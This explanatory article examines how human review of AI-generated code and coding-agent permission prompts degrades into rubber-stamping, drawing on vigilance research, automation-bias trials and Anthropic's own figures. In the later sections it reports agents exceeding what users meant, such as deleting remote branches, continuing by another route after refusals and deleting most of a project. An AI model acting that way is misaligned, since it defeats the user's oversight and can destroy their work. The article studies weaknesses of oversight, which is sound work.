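# Signs that human review of high-volume AI-generated technical work has become rubber-stamping

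## What human review is for and what makes it nominal

In human review, a person examines a piece of technical work and can accept it, refuse it or send it back before anyone relies on it. Software teams review code changes, journals and conferences review papers, and users of coding agents (AI systems that write and run code over many steps with limited human direction) review the agents' requests to take actions such as deleting files. Review is substantive when the examination can find faults and lead to rejection or correction. It is nominal, or a rubber stamp, when a person approves the work without any examination that could have changed the decision. AI systems now produce code and analyses faster than people can read them, but reviewers can still keep up by approving work they haven't fully read.

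Software teams usually review code one pull request at a time. A pull request is a proposed change to a codebase that its author submits for review before the team merges it (makes it part of the code). The reviewer sees the lines that the change adds and removes, along with the author's description. To review the change properly, the reviewer has to work out what it should do, whether it does that, what it might break elsewhere, and whether the tests would catch the breakage. The reviewer comments, the author revises, and eventually the reviewer presses "approve".

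A peer reviewer similarly judges whether a manuscript's methods support its conclusions, then advises an editor to accept it, reject it or ask for revisions. Reviewers seldom rerun the experiments, so they take a good deal on trust. A permission prompt from a coding agent involves a much smaller review. The agent displays the command it is about to run and waits for a person to approve or reject it. The command may be only one line, but the person has to know what it would do on that particular machine, and some commands have effects that nobody can undo.

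How much a reviewer vouches for by approving a change varies between organisations. A developer who adds a "Reviewed-by" line to a Linux kernel patch states that they have carried out a technical review, reported any concerns to the submitter, and believe that no serious technical issues remain. In May 2026 kernel developers were arguing over whether a bot could make that statement. Under Google's looser standard, quoted by Willison (2019), reviewers should favour approving a change once it definitely improves the overall health of the code, even if it is imperfect. A bug in an approved change therefore does not by itself show that the reviewer was at fault. It should count as a fault in the review only if the reviewer ought to have stopped it under the standard in force.

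In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Wang (2026) describes practice at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code. Wang writes that review serves to spread an understanding of the codebase across the team as well as to catch faults. Wang also objects to the premise that human reading is what matters, arguing that whether a human read the code is an imprecise proxy for what could go wrong with a change and which check, automated or human, is the right one to catch it. That seems fair for catching faults, but it works less well for spreading understanding, since nobody comes to understand code that only machines have read.

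Wang's team has acted on the argument by using a classifier that sorts pull requests by risk and decides whether each needs approval from zero, one or two people. The team wants most changes to merge with at most one human involved, who can be the author. Anthropic now sells a version of this, launched in beta in November, that can approve routine changes under a policy the customer's team writes (Help Net Security, *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review*, 2026). When Anthropic first released its automated reviewer, it still called approval a human decision (*Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*). Anyone counting approvals now has to check first whether a person or a machine gave them. A machine approval under a written policy is not nominal human review, because no person has claimed to have reviewed the change.

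### How much there is to review

The volume figures that follow are all Anthropic's counts of its own work. Anthropic (2026) reported merging about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day in September. The September figure looks more like the busiest day than a monthly average. Willison (2026), in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, reproduced the company's chart, which shows weekday merges rising from around 1,000 in January to about 17,000 in early September, with a peak of 30,401 on 9 September. Even 17,000 is nearly seven times the May figure.

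In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, Anthropic reported that Claude made over 90% of its code contributions in September, and that daily code per engineer over the preceding three months was more than 45 times the 2024 average. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) pointed out that the prospectus doesn't define "contribution" and that Anthropic concedes no third party has verified several of its operating metrics. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave the equivalent figures as over 80% of merged lines and eight times the 2024 rate. Anthropic warned then that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but line counts are a reasonable measure for studying review because reviewers have to read those lines.

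Research is harder to count. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's estimate for its own research and development, but a share of the work doesn't show how many conclusions a person would have to check.

### No time, no inclination, no ability

A reviewer may lack the time to examine the work, the inclination to examine it, or the ability to judge it. These problems often occur together but need different remedies, and extra hours only help with the lack of time.

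Anthropic wrote in June that human code review had become a new bottleneck, and explained this by Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. For a rough estimate, suppose that an engineer spent a fifth of the day reading colleagues' code in 2024 and now does nothing else, so reading time has risen fivefold. If code per engineer has risen 45-fold, each line gets a ninth of the reading time it used to get, even with no time left for design or meetings. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that the median Anthropic employee actually spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, and that 80% of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting on human input.

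Non-programmers also lack time to review AI output. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimated in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents produce. Many have turned to building tools that monitor the agents, so that they can supervise without reading. Anthropic's customers describe a milder version of the problem, in which many pull requests, as Anthropic put it, "get skims rather than deep reads". A skim can still catch something, so lack of time probably makes review less thorough well before it makes it nominal.

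According to the same announcement, 16% of Anthropic's pull requests received substantive comments before the company ran its automated reviewer on nearly all of them, and 54% did afterwards. The 84% that initially received no such comments may still have been read, since a reviewer can read a sound change closely and have nothing to add. The increase doesn't show that people are reading more, because the automated reviewer also posts comments.

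Other reviewers could check the work but don't. ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* reports that half of developers say they don't bother to check AI-generated code because it takes longer than reviewing a colleague's. ITPro does not name the survey, so the figure is weak evidence, but the reason is plausible. Inc. Russia cites a Drexel University professor who describes how the habit forms. The system works reliably for months, and the employee learns that checking rarely changes the result. When the system finally fails, everyone expects that same employee to step in and answer for it. Yet the employee was right about the checks, because when faults are rare, most checks find nothing and a person who skips one usually gets away with it.

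Lack of ability is the least visible of the three, because a reviewer can open the change, read every line and still be unable to tell whether it is good. That review is also nominal under the definition above, since the examination could not have changed the decision. Anthropic reported that some of its employees worry about losing the deeper skills needed to write and critique code. One employee quoted in *When AI builds itself* described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I’ve been up to anymore". According to Infobae's *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic's amended prospectus says the company does not expect to be able to use Claude safely to build successive frontier models fully autonomously, without meaningful human supervision or understanding.

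A reviewer may also be able to catch only some kinds of fault. *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」*, an article on the Japanese technology site @IT, reports that the engineers who built Anthropic's new source-control system all rated Claude as better than themselves at writing code. They now review the intent of each change and no longer read it line by line. They also said they had often stopped Claude when it violated a core constraint or over-engineered a solution, so their review of the design was substantive. But their approval is nominal for mistakes in lines that nobody read, because it carries no information about them.

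### The arithmetic of an approval rate

The approval rate is the share of reviewed items that the reviewer approves, and it is usually the easiest number to get. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, for example, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to a company post quoted by the newsletter writer mvidmar. A rate that high can suggest rubber-stamping, but whether it does depends on four other quantities.

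Let p be the defect prevalence, the share of items that really contain a fault. Let r be the share of items that the reviewer really examines, as opposed to merely approving. Among the examined items, let d be the detection rate, the share of faulty ones that the reviewer catches, and let f be the false rejection rate, the share of sound ones that the reviewer wrongly refuses. Assume that whatever the reviewer does not examine goes through, and that the examined items are no more or less faulty than the rest. A rejection then requires an examination (r), followed either by a fault that the reviewer catches (pd) or by a sound item that the reviewer refuses in error ((1 − p)f). Everything else is an approval:

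approval rate = 1 − r[pd + (1 − p)f]

Suppose a reviewer handles 1,000 items and never errs on those they examine, so d = 1 and f = 0. In the first case, 3% of the items are faulty (p = 3%) and the reviewer examines every item (r = 100%). The reviewer rejects the 30 faulty items and approves the other 970, so the approval rate is 97% and no faulty item is approved.

Suppose instead that p is 20% and r is 15%. There are 200 faulty items. The reviewer examines 150 items, rejects the 30 faulty ones among them, and approves the other 120 along with the 850 unopened ones. The approval rate is again 97%, but the reviewer has approved 170 of the 200 faulty items.

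Swapping the values of r and d changes neither number. A reviewer who reads all 1,000 items but recognises only 15% of the faults also rejects 30 and lets 170 through. When f is zero, r and d enter the formula only as a product, so the approval rate cannot distinguish a reviewer who did not read the items from one who read them but could not recognise the faults. Steady rejections don't prove that a reviewer is reading the items either. Someone who rejects 3% of items at random, without reading any, also has an approval rate of 97% and stops 6 of the 200 faults on average.

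The worked cases set d at 1, which overstates how many faults reviewers catch. When Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, it found that an automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of them before release, so the checks in place at the time had missed detectable bugs. The formula also assumes that the examined items are as faulty as the rest, but reviewers do not choose items at random. If the reviewer in the second case chose the 150 riskiest-looking items and those held 120 of the 200 faults, the approval rate would fall to 88% and only 80 faults would escape. The reviewer would read the same amount, and the approval rate would be lower because the review was better, not because the work was worse.

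An approval rate is more useful alongside an independent estimate of p. A reviewer who rejects 3% of items can have caught faults in at most 3% of them. If 20% of the items are faulty, the reviewer must have approved faulty items amounting to at least 17% of the total, whatever the values of r, d and f. In general, an approval rate above 1 − p means that faults are getting through. The rate alone can't show whether the reviewer read the items carefully, because careful readers also miss subtle faults.

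So an approval rate alone, whether 97% or 100%, cannot show rubber-stamping, since a batch with no faults deserves full approval. Showing it also requires estimates of p, r, d and f. Estimating p requires ground truth, an independent answer to check the reviewer's verdicts against. Estimating r requires some record of what the reviewer opened and worked through, estimating d requires items with known faults, and estimating f requires a second look at the work the reviewer rejected.

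## Why reviewers' attention falls as volume and trust rise

Reviewers tend to examine a smaller share of items, and catch a smaller share of the faults in them, late in a long session, when faults are rare, when the work comes from a machine that is usually right, and when most warnings prove false. Psychologists began studying these effects long before anyone reviewed AI output, so much of the evidence comes from radar screens, X-rays and search displays, where the task is simpler than reading code. Recent trials that gave doctors and programmers wrong answers from an AI system more closely resemble the review of AI-generated technical work.

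### Long watches

During the Second World War, British radar operators on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched for the blips of German submarines. They were well trained and had strong reasons to concentrate, but the longer they watched, the more blips they missed, according to *Workload Transition*. At the Royal Air Force's request, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem in the laboratory. He built a dial whose pointer moved in small regular jumps and occasionally made a double jump. Participants typically watched it for two hours and pressed a button at each double jump. They missed noticeably more double jumps after the first half-hour, a decline that psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

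Mackworth also looked for remedies. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

*Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks* reports a modern version of the experiment, with a task closer to pressing "approve". Participants responded routinely to most items and had to hold back on occasional ones. In the demanding version, they held back correctly 59% of the time in the first block and 50% in the fourth. In the easier version, they stayed at about 65% throughout, so the decline is not inevitable. But *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* reanalysed data from 617 people and found that detections fell steadily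 with time on the task.

Psychologists still disagree about what declines. Signal detection theory, the usual framework, assumes that each item arouses some degree of suspicion in the observer. Faulty items arouse more on average than sound ones, but the ranges overlap, so the observer reports a fault only when suspicion passes a threshold. Detections can fall because the observer has become worse at telling faulty items from sound ones (lower sensitivity) or because the threshold has risen. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory attributed the decline in detections to a higher threshold, while J. Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate describe a third possibility, that the observer has stopped looking. A break might help in that case, but it may not help a reviewer who notices something odd and lets it go.

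### Rare faults

Wolfe and colleagues varied how often a target appeared in a visual search task. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* says researchers have also found this effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers, so practice on the job doesn't remove it. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts real prevalence in cancer screening and baggage checks well below 1%.

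Part of the effect may be rational. In signal detection theory, the best threshold depends on the defect prevalence p and on what each kind of mistake costs. A reviewer should refuse an item when the evidence is more probable for a faulty item than for a sound one by at least this factor:

((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a wrong refusal / cost of a missed fault)

Suppose 10 items in 1,000 are faulty, and the reviewer's suspicion is normally distributed for both faulty and sound items, with averages two standard deviations apart. With a threshold halfway between the averages, the reviewer catches about 8 of the 10 faults but wrongly refuses 157 sound items. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the reviewer should refuse almost nothing and catch only one fault in ten, because sound items outnumber faulty ones 99 to 1. The halfway threshold is right if a missed fault does 99 times as much harm as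 a wrong refusal. In practice, the reviewer has to argue with the author immediately after a wrong refusal, while a missed fault may cause harm months later, to someone else.

In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering.

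Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, including having searchers work in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one raised detection, which was to insert bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback among the ordinary ones. False alarms also rose, which is consistent with people lowering their thresholds. These results are discouraging for teams that hope to fix code review by adding a second approver or setting a minimum reading time, although a search display is a poor model of a pull request.

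### Wrong advice and too many warnings

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output and look less hard for evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice despite contrary information, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine didn't prompt them. In code review, merging an AI's mistaken fix would be an error of commission, and overlooking a security hole because an automated reviewer hadn't flagged it would be an error of omission.

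Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of studies from aviation, medicine and the military explained automation bias by how people divide their attention, as summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). It found that people skip independent checks most when they have a lot else to think about. On that account, volume and trust can't be treated as separate problems, because a busy reviewer has more reason to rely on the machine.

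The best-known figures come from a mammography experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers made up the suggestions, and a 30% error rate would be very high for a product in use, so the fall in a hospital may be a different size.

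People do not always defer to machines. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared West Point cadets with the general public and found that 3.9% of cadets and 9.0% of the public followed incorrect advice. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. The experiment tested only errors of commission, so it does not measure what people overlook when a machine gives no advice.

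People can also stop paying attention to warnings that come too often, which is known as alert fatigue. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes network security analysts who must investigate large numbers of alerts one by one, although most are false positives. The paper doesn't measure how many real threats the analysts dismiss, but the false positives give them a reason to stop reading closely. If 2 alerts in 100 are real, an analyst who dismisses everything unread is right 98 times. Drug warnings in hospital software and permission prompts from coding agents can lead to the same habit, since most of them interrupt someone who was doing nothing dangerous.

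### Experts given wrong answers by AI

In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan gave 44 physicians six written cases to diagnose and let them consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to evaluate their output. For half of them, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that diagnostic accuracy averaged 84.9% among physicians given error-free advice and 73.3% among those given the flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

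The average probably understates the damage, because half the cases in the flawed set came with sound advice and, according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all. If both groups did equally well on the cases with sound advice, accuracy on the other three fell by about 28 points. But neither group worked without AI, so some of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than believing bad advice. The 20 hours of training did not fully protect physicians, but it may still have helped, since the trial included no untrained physicians for comparison.

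Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases, with or without advice from GPT-4. The errors in the advice were ones GPT-4 had made by itself. When the model gave a wrong diagnosis with little or no explanation, radiologists gave the same diagnosis in 25% to 31% of cases. When it listed five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, they matched its wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of cases. Some radiologists may have reached the wrong diagnosis independently, so these figures may overstate how often they deferred to the model.

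Advice that set out its reasoning step by step raised overall accuracy by 12.2 points compared with no AI, even though the model was sometimes wrong. The model was also right more often in this format, which may explain the format's advantage over the others. That advantage disappeared when the researchers kept only the cases where the model's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, concludes that explanations don't reliably reduce automation bias and can occasionally increase trust in wrong advice.

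*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is the closest experiment to everyday review of AI code. Thirty-six programmers each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automated checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden defect in two. Participants were told that the checks covered only basic functionality, but they resolved the hidden defect in only 28 of 71 attempts. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

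That experiment had no group reviewing human-written code, so it can't show how many of the same defects people would have missed in a colleague's work. The tasks also varied widely in difficulty, and the share of participants who resolved the defect ranged from 8% to 75%. The experiment does show that programmers who are free to inspect, run and edit a single function can still confidently approve a faulty one.

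### Who resists, and what helps

Knowing the subject helps reviewers catch defects more reliably than knowing the AI tool does. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners resolved 17% of hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though the advanced group had only seven members. Participants who often delegated work to agents did no better than those who seldom did.

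Some studies of doctors show that experience protects more strongly against wrong AI output. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written breast-imaging cases with right or wrong estimates of cancer risk. Early-stage residents chose the correct management in 77.3% of cases with right estimates and 45.3% with wrong ones. Advanced residents' results barely changed, at 90.7% and 89.3%. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers called 63.3% of scans unremarkable without a false AI finding and 23.3% with one, while very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%.

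Both medical studies were small. The wrong estimates in the first differed from the right ones by at least 33 percentage points, so a specialist could probably spot them. Dratsch's experienced radiologists did much worse. Experience seems to help when the reviewer can reach a firm answer without the machine, which a senior engineer reading an unfamiliar part of a codebase may not be able to do.

Warnings often fail to stop people from following wrong AI advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites an experiment on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed incorrect AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. A more specific warning worked better in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 physicians. Three of the six ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations in the trial were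 wrong. The treatment group saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a numerical rating and a coloured traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the benchmark figure and the case ratings together, so the benchmark figure may have contributed little. A reviewer who relies on the traffic light has also shifted some of their trust to the three models that produced the ratings.

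Other aids have made people faster or more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed an interface that spelled out a task's requirements and an agent's assumptions. Users found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people who received AI-generated research questions to guide their checking judged a language model's answers no better overall, and did worse in one wave of the study. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which AI-written reviews saved expert developers no time and led them to more low-severity issues but no more high-severity ones, presumably because the developers were paying attention to the wrong things.

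Feedback has a better record than urging people to pay attention. It reduced the decline in vigilance that Mackworth observed, and *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* reports the same effect in a difficult perceptual task. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden defects resolved then rose from 28% to 51%. Every participant received the results, so practice may explain some of the gain.

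### How the causes compound

A better AI makes fewer mistakes, so its users come to trust it after seeing a long run of good work. People also miss a larger share of mistakes when mistakes are rare. One of the 12 people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

Their experiment contains a small sign of the same process. Participants resolved a hidden defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came immediately after a visible failure, and in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. One good result may have been enough to relax them again. But the 1-in-11 figure comes from six participants, and overall participants did no better after a visible failure (40%) than before one (39%), so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

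If reviewers of AI work missed faults at the rates Wolfe found for people searching a display, they would miss 7% at 50% prevalence and 30% at 1% prevalence. In 1,000 items, they would let through 35 of 500 faults in the first case and 3 of 10 in the second. Users are better off per item in the second case because the improvement in the AI far outweighs the decline in the reviewers. But the reviewers catch only 7 faults instead of 465, or about one for every 143 items they read. Few people would stay careful at that rate, and a manager could reasonably ask whether the reading is worth its cost.

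Higher volume can cancel the improvement. In this example, escaped faults return to 35 when the number of items grows nearly twelvefold, even if reviewers examine each one as carefully as before. The example assumes that the fault rate falls fiftyfold, which is generous for any AI system. If it falls less, a smaller increase in volume would cancel the improvement.

The remaining faults may also be harder to find. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI as its output becomes harder to verify. If obvious mistakes disappear first as models improve, reviewers will see fewer faults and need more effort to recognise each one. With fewer faults to find, they will also learn less often that they missed one, and so get less of the feedback that keeps people alert.

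Sorting the work by risk can break part of this cycle. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* notes that when an AI sorts scans by risk, radiologists read lists with a higher proportion of cancers, which may unconsciously change their threshold for flagging an abnormality. A classifier that sends only risky code changes to human reviewers, like the one Wang's team uses, should likewise make faults more common in what they read. That should raise their detection rate, but also lead them to reject more sound changes. They will still miss any fault in a change the classifier marks as safe, because no person will read it.

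## Approval rates and fatigue in permission prompts for coding agents

Permission prompts combine most of the conditions under which reviewers miss faults. They also leave unusually good records, because the software can log every answer.

In a coding agent, a language model proposes an action, a surrounding program carries it out and returns the result, and the model then proposes the next action. Before some actions, the program stops and asks the user for approval. By default, Claude Code asks before it runs commands or modifies files, according to Anthropic's early 2026 post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Claude Code reads and searches files without asking. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reports approval prompts in 15 of 21 agent products and notes that a single request to restructure a program's login code can trigger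 dozens.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user had asked Codex to replace one word in one file. Codex displayed a dense line of code and asked whether to run it. The line chained together several commands that checked that the file existed, made the replacement, and searched the file to confirm the result. A user had to work through these commands to answer properly. One of the available answers was to approve and skip all future questions about the editing command.

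### Rejected commands and rejected plans

In the early 2026 post, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gave 97%, so refusals had fallen from 7% to 3%. Anthropic doesn't say which users or periods the two figures cover. Refusals may have fallen because the models improved, the users changed, or people paid less attention. The company concedes that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high rate suggests many users are clicking reflexively.

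Anthropic supports that argument by noting that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval before starting work. Users are therefore willing to say no. But this doesn't prove that they read commands less carefully than plans, because a plan covers many commands. A user with an independent 3% chance of refusing each of 16 commands would refuse at least one in 39% of such batches.

People also have more reasons to reject a plan. They can turn down a safe one because they prefer another approach, and rejecting it before work begins wastes little effort. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), while 34% stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A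 plan describes the direction of the work in ordinary prose, so a user can judge it without interpreting commands.

### One dangerous command per session

Neither percentage measures the detection rate, so Anthropic ran an experiment to measure it. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

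Testers refused only 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The automated classifier that Anthropic was introducing blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. It let through 6 that testers had refused.

The fall in refusals from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue and resembles the vigilance decrement in Mackworth's dial-watchers, but fatigue within the session explains few of the misses. If everyone had refused at the early rate, about 179 testers would have caught the command, 36 more than did, and roughly 870 would still have approved it. Most of the misses may have happened because testers already had a habit of approving, didn't care about a project that wasn't theirs, or couldn't tell what the command did.

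Even the decline is uncertain. Anthropic doesn't say that it randomised the point at which the dangerous command appeared. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts, so those who had already answered 50 may have been more careless from the start. Anthropic doesn't give the size of each group either. If no group in between did better than the early one, an overall rate of 13.6% means the late group had at most about 300 testers, about 15 of whom refused, and it may have been much smaller.

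Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the result doesn't show whether about one tester in seven catches nearly every such command and the rest catch none, or every tester catches about one in seven. In the first case, an employer could solve much of the problem by choosing the right people to answer prompts. In the second, it would have to change the prompts or stop relying on them.

The artificial project probably lowered the detection rate, since testers had no files of their own to lose, but knowing they were being evaluated may have raised it. It is also unclear how well they could judge a command. Anthropic describes them as professional testers, but the wording in a chart caption reproduced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) is "paid developers", who would be more likely to recognise a destructive command.

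Anthropic also had a commercial interest in a low figure, because it published the experiment in the post announcing that the classifier would become the default. In its earlier, more cautious post, Anthropic wrote that switching to the classifier was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. Willison accepts that people tire of confirming things, but wants more independent verification of the company's claims about resisting malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads.

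Data from real use support the same conclusion, though less directly. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those run under the classifier. A model graded the harm, and the sample excluded unflagged sessions, so these percentages don't measure the risk in an ordinary session.

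People can do much better in other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people from outside the software industry approved or refused each of 18 actions by an AI assistant during a simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants blocked these seven actions 59.6% of the time and approved the actions that the task required 94.1% of the time.

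Participants in Yan's experiment had an easier job than Anthropic's testers in several ways. They spent about 142 seconds on the whole day's decisions, and the prompts were in plain language. Out-of-bounds requests made up 39% of the total, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one bad request in a session that could run past 50 prompts. Some of the approvals in Yan's experiment may not have been mistakes, since 30 of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which a traveller might well welcome.

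Another group in the same experiment set standing rules before the day began, and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They saw fewer prompts (10.9 on average) but approved 67% of the out-of-bounds actions that reached them, compared with 40% in the group that decided on everything. This counts against the idea that fewer prompts restore attention, but the comparison is loose because Yan recruited some of the rule-setters later without random assignment, and their own rules determined which prompts they saw.

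### What users say they read

Developers describe themselves as more careful than Anthropic's testers turned out to be. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default (some chose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. The true share is probably higher, because the survey relied on self-reports.

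The interviews give some idea of how the habit forms. One practitioner worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after repeated, similar requests. Another said clicking something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool. A third approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver work. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or time pressure rather than preference. Products that use past approvals to predict what a user would allow may therefore be learning from clicks that involved no decision.

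Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be more careful than others with its permission prompts. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

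Developers who knew about the dangers reported less careful review. Of those who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice, 70% said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. People who notice bad practice may also be franker about their own, which could explain part of the gap. The sample also calls for some caution, because only 203 of 583 submissions passed checks for rushed, duplicated and suspicious answers.

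Developers who inspected diffs, which show the lines a change adds and removes, were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other kinds of sensitive action without careful review.

### Prompts that hide the effect

Reading a permission prompt closely helps only if the prompt contains what the user needs to know. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dating from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. They counted user review as a contributing cause in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Some reports fell into both groups.

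A request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the file contains. A standard build command may also start a malicious script inside a component the program uses, and that script may read the user's login keys. The prompt shows only the build command, so even a user who reads it carefully cannot learn from it that the script will run.

Other commands are easy to understand but dangerous because they don't match what the user meant. Anthropic describes a case, adapted from its internal incident log, in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of development in the code). The agent tried to delete branches from the remote copy of the project, but the user may have meant only those on their own machine. To catch the mistake at a permission prompt, the user would have had to notice which copy the command named.

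When a user refuses a permission request, coding agents often look for another way to do the task. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued by another route. The practitioner couldn't tell whether that route still respected the refusals. Many such alternatives are harmless, but a rejected command in a log doesn't prove that the user prevented its effect.

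The incident reports can't show how often prompts work, because people rarely report commands they refused. The known cases suggest that keeping prompts switched on would have helped more often than making them informative.

### Users who switch the prompts off

Many users have arranged to see fewer prompts. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of people actively using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking for approval, a share that was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. It counted 5% who allowed any command and another 43% who allowed any code in a language such as Python, which it considers essentially equivalent. About 62% had used a mode that bypasses permissions or had clicked "don't ask again" for a command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode.

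The approval rate excludes all of these actions, so it would still be 97% if each user saw only one prompt a week. Review coverage, the share of actions that a person reviews, falls instead. If users mostly silenced prompts about harmless commands, the remaining prompts should be riskier and refusals more common. Anthropic's two figures moved the other way, though they may not be comparable. Some users also switch off more than they intend. Zhong and colleagues cite a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, who disabled its delete protection so that it could clear up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

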